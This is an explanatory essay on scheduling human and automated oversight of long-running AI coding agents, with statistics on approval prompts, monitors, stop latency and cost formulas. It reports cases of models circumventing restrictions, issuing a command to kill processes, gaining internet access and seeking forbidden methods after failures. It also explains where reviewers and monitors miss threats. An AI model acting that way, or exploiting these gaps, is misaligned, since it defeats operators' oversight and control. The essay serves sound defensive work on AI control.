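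Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. These questions are useful, but an operator can't rely on them for oversight, since agents often keep going when they should stop.

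### What approval prompts catch

More recent figures suggest that people approve nearly every request. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report a week of data from the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's programming tool. Kiro paused for approval on 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of these requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned approval prompts off from the start.

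A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 99% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The share of dangerous requests that reviewers catch is a more useful measure. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure for human review, which caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. An automated check caught 89%. Anthropic published these results, alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers, when it made automatic approval the default in Claude Code. The low human figure therefore supported Anthropic's decision, and both figures depend on which commands count as dangerous.

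People did better in an online game where they had to approve or block an agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from the game and found that the average player missed a third of the threats. About 7% of players approved every command, and only 20.8% caught every threat without blocking more than one in five safe commands. But about a third of the commands were threats, and the players knew it was a test. Dangerous commands are much rarer in ordinary work, which may partly explain why Anthropic's figure for human review is so much lower.

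People who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use programming agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The finished code may not show that the agent read private files or contacted an outside server while writing it.

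Approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying attention after too many prompts, is a plausible explanation, but none of these studies tests it. They measure how much people miss, without following the same reviewers as the prompts accumulate. Testing it would also require a comparison group. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that 669 developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived in their projects, but reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents. Researchers could test for fatigue directly by planting dangerous requests among safe ones and varying how many prompts each person receives per hour.

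If fatigue is real, it undermines the interval formula, which gives shorter intervals when reviewers miss more errors. Suppose each error does damage $D = 10$ per step, and an operator who reviews every 20 steps catches 90% of errors. The total cost is then 1.32 per step, and the formula gives an interval of about 6 steps. Reviewing every 5 steps would cut the cost to 0.71 if the catch rate stayed at 90%. If the extra reviews lowered the catch rate to 40%, the cost would be 1.40, slightly higher than with reviews every 20 steps.

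One option is to ask people for approval less often. Kiro's new review feature uses a language model to approve routine actions and block unsafe ones, and sends only the uncertain cases to the user. The remaining prompts are more likely to need a real decision. But if the model wrongly classifies an action as routine, no person reviews it.

### Monitoring whole runs

Checking actions one at a time can miss a plan that is harmful only as a whole. After failures led OpenAI to pause one of its long-running models, the company added a monitor that reads the run as it develops and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who examines it and can resume it if the alarm was false.

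OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and past failures are an easier test than new ones. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop, and only a timeout prevented harm.

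A monitor that reads everything can use a lot of compute, so it makes sense to combine checks that need little compute with ones that need more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers. The first layer uses probes to check a model's internal activity for warning signs. The next layers are, in order, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

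The checkpoint literature offers a way to calculate the savings. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing*, extended Young's formula to several levels of checkpoint, each with its own cost $C_\ell$ and error rate $\lambda_\ell$. At the best intervals, the total cost per step is approximately

$$\sum_\ell \sqrt{2\lambda_\ell C_\ell}.$$

Suppose a person's review costs as much as 20 steps and finds every error. With one error per 100 steps, the best interval between reviews is 63 steps, and the total cost is 0.63 steps for every step the agent takes. If an automated check that costs half a step can find 80% of the errors, running it every 11 steps and having a person review for the rest every 141 steps reduces the total cost to 0.37.

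### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

A check-in lowers risk only if the reviewer can detect a problem, stop the agent and repair what it has done. If a reviewer detects 80% of problems, stops the agent in 90% of those cases, and repairs the damage in 70% of those, the check-in prevents lasting harm only about half the time.

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). More frequent checks could have saved at most 15 minutes of that. An agent that takes a step every 10 seconds would take 900 steps in two and a half hours.

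A delay of $d$ steps between detection and stopping adds $\lambda Dd$ to the cost per step. Like the cost of irreversible actions, this doesn't depend on the interval, so the only way to reduce it is to stop the agent faster.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's current approach. OpenAI monitors all its staff's use of models with tools. When staff use its programming agent, it requires an automated reviewer by default, and the reviewer returns risky actions to the user. For research work, the company built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system also stops the output if it fails itself. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop.

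An agent that takes one step every 10 seconds takes only three or four steps during a 35-second delay. But the delay starts only after a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the model, so a run can still continue for hours if that decision is slow. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo the damage, and an operator still needs saved versions of files and a record of the agent's outside actions to do that.

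### Fixed intervals and triggers

A harness can start a review when something suspicious happens instead of waiting for the next scheduled check-in. Three useful triggers are a refused action, several failures in a row and a change of plan. A refused action may be the first of several attempts to get around a restriction. Repeated failures can mean the task is impossible, which is when some agents start looking for forbidden methods. A change of plan, such as editing files the original plan did not mention, may be an early sign of goal drift.

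Triggers react quickly, but only to errors that leave a sign. If an agent misreads its instructions and every test passes, nothing sets off a review. Catching those errors still requires scheduled check-ins, though they can be less frequent. In the first example, with $C = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, triggers that immediately caught 75% of the errors would leave 0.0025 errors per step for the scheduled reviews. The best interval would double from 20 steps to 40, and the combined loss from the scheduled reviews and the errors left to them would halve from 0.20 to 0.10 per step. The triggers would be worth having if they caused fewer than about one false alarm every 24 steps.

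Equal intervals are the best schedule only if the error rate is constant. Young remarked that failures tend to cluster in practice, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. An agent's repairs can fail in the same way, which is a reason to check again soon after each repair. If the error rate quadruples after the harness summarises the agent's history, the interval should be half as long while the rate stays that high.

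Little direct evidence shows which combination works best. When Chen and colleagues first searched for research on long-running agents, only 10 of the 1,419 papers they kept were mainly about the theory of failure, reliability or oversight.

### A schedule for a coding agent

Suppose an agent has to fix a fault in a company's program, with a step limit of 100 that a reviewer can renew. The schedule below rests on these invented assumptions:

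- The agent works on its own copy of the code, and the harness saves a version at every check, so a reviewer can undo any ordinary step.
- Each step in undetected error wastes one step of work ($D = 1$).
- Automated checks can find errors that arise at a rate of 0.008 per step. Only a person can find the rest, which arise at 0.002 per step.
- An automated check costs half a step, and a person's review costs as much as 20 steps.
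- Each check catches 80% of the errors it can find, independently of earlier checks.
- Both error rates stay constant unless a trigger suggests otherwise.

The formula for imperfect reviews gives 9.1 steps between automated checks and 115 between human reviews. Rounding these to 10 and 100 raises the total cost by about 1% and makes the human review coincide with the decision to renew the step limit.

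| When | Who reviews | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | Tests and a monitoring model | The harness restores the last good version if they find an error |
| Every 100 steps | A person | The person renews the limit, corrects the agent or ends the run |
| Before any irreversible action, or any change outside the agent's copy | A person | The action waits for approval |
| After a refused action, five failures in a row or a change of plan | The monitoring model, then a person if it is unsure | The run pauses until the review is complete |
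| After the harness summarises the history | An automated check | The harness restores any missing rules |

If nobody answers a request for review, the run stays paused.

At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's data, the person would approve about one irreversible action per 100 steps, in addition to handling the scheduled review, changes outside the copy and any alarms. At Kiro's rate of requests, the same run would produce about 16 prompts. Not counting approvals and triggered reviews, oversight and remaining errors add the equivalent of about 0.46 steps to each step of work: 0.20 for the person's time, 0.05 for the automated checks and 0.21 for the errors.

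The schedule depends most on the first two assumptions. If the agent worked directly on the live program and each step in error did 25 times as much damage, the intervals would shrink to about 2 steps for the automated checks and 23 for the person. Giving the agent a separate copy of the code would usually take less work than reviewing it that often.
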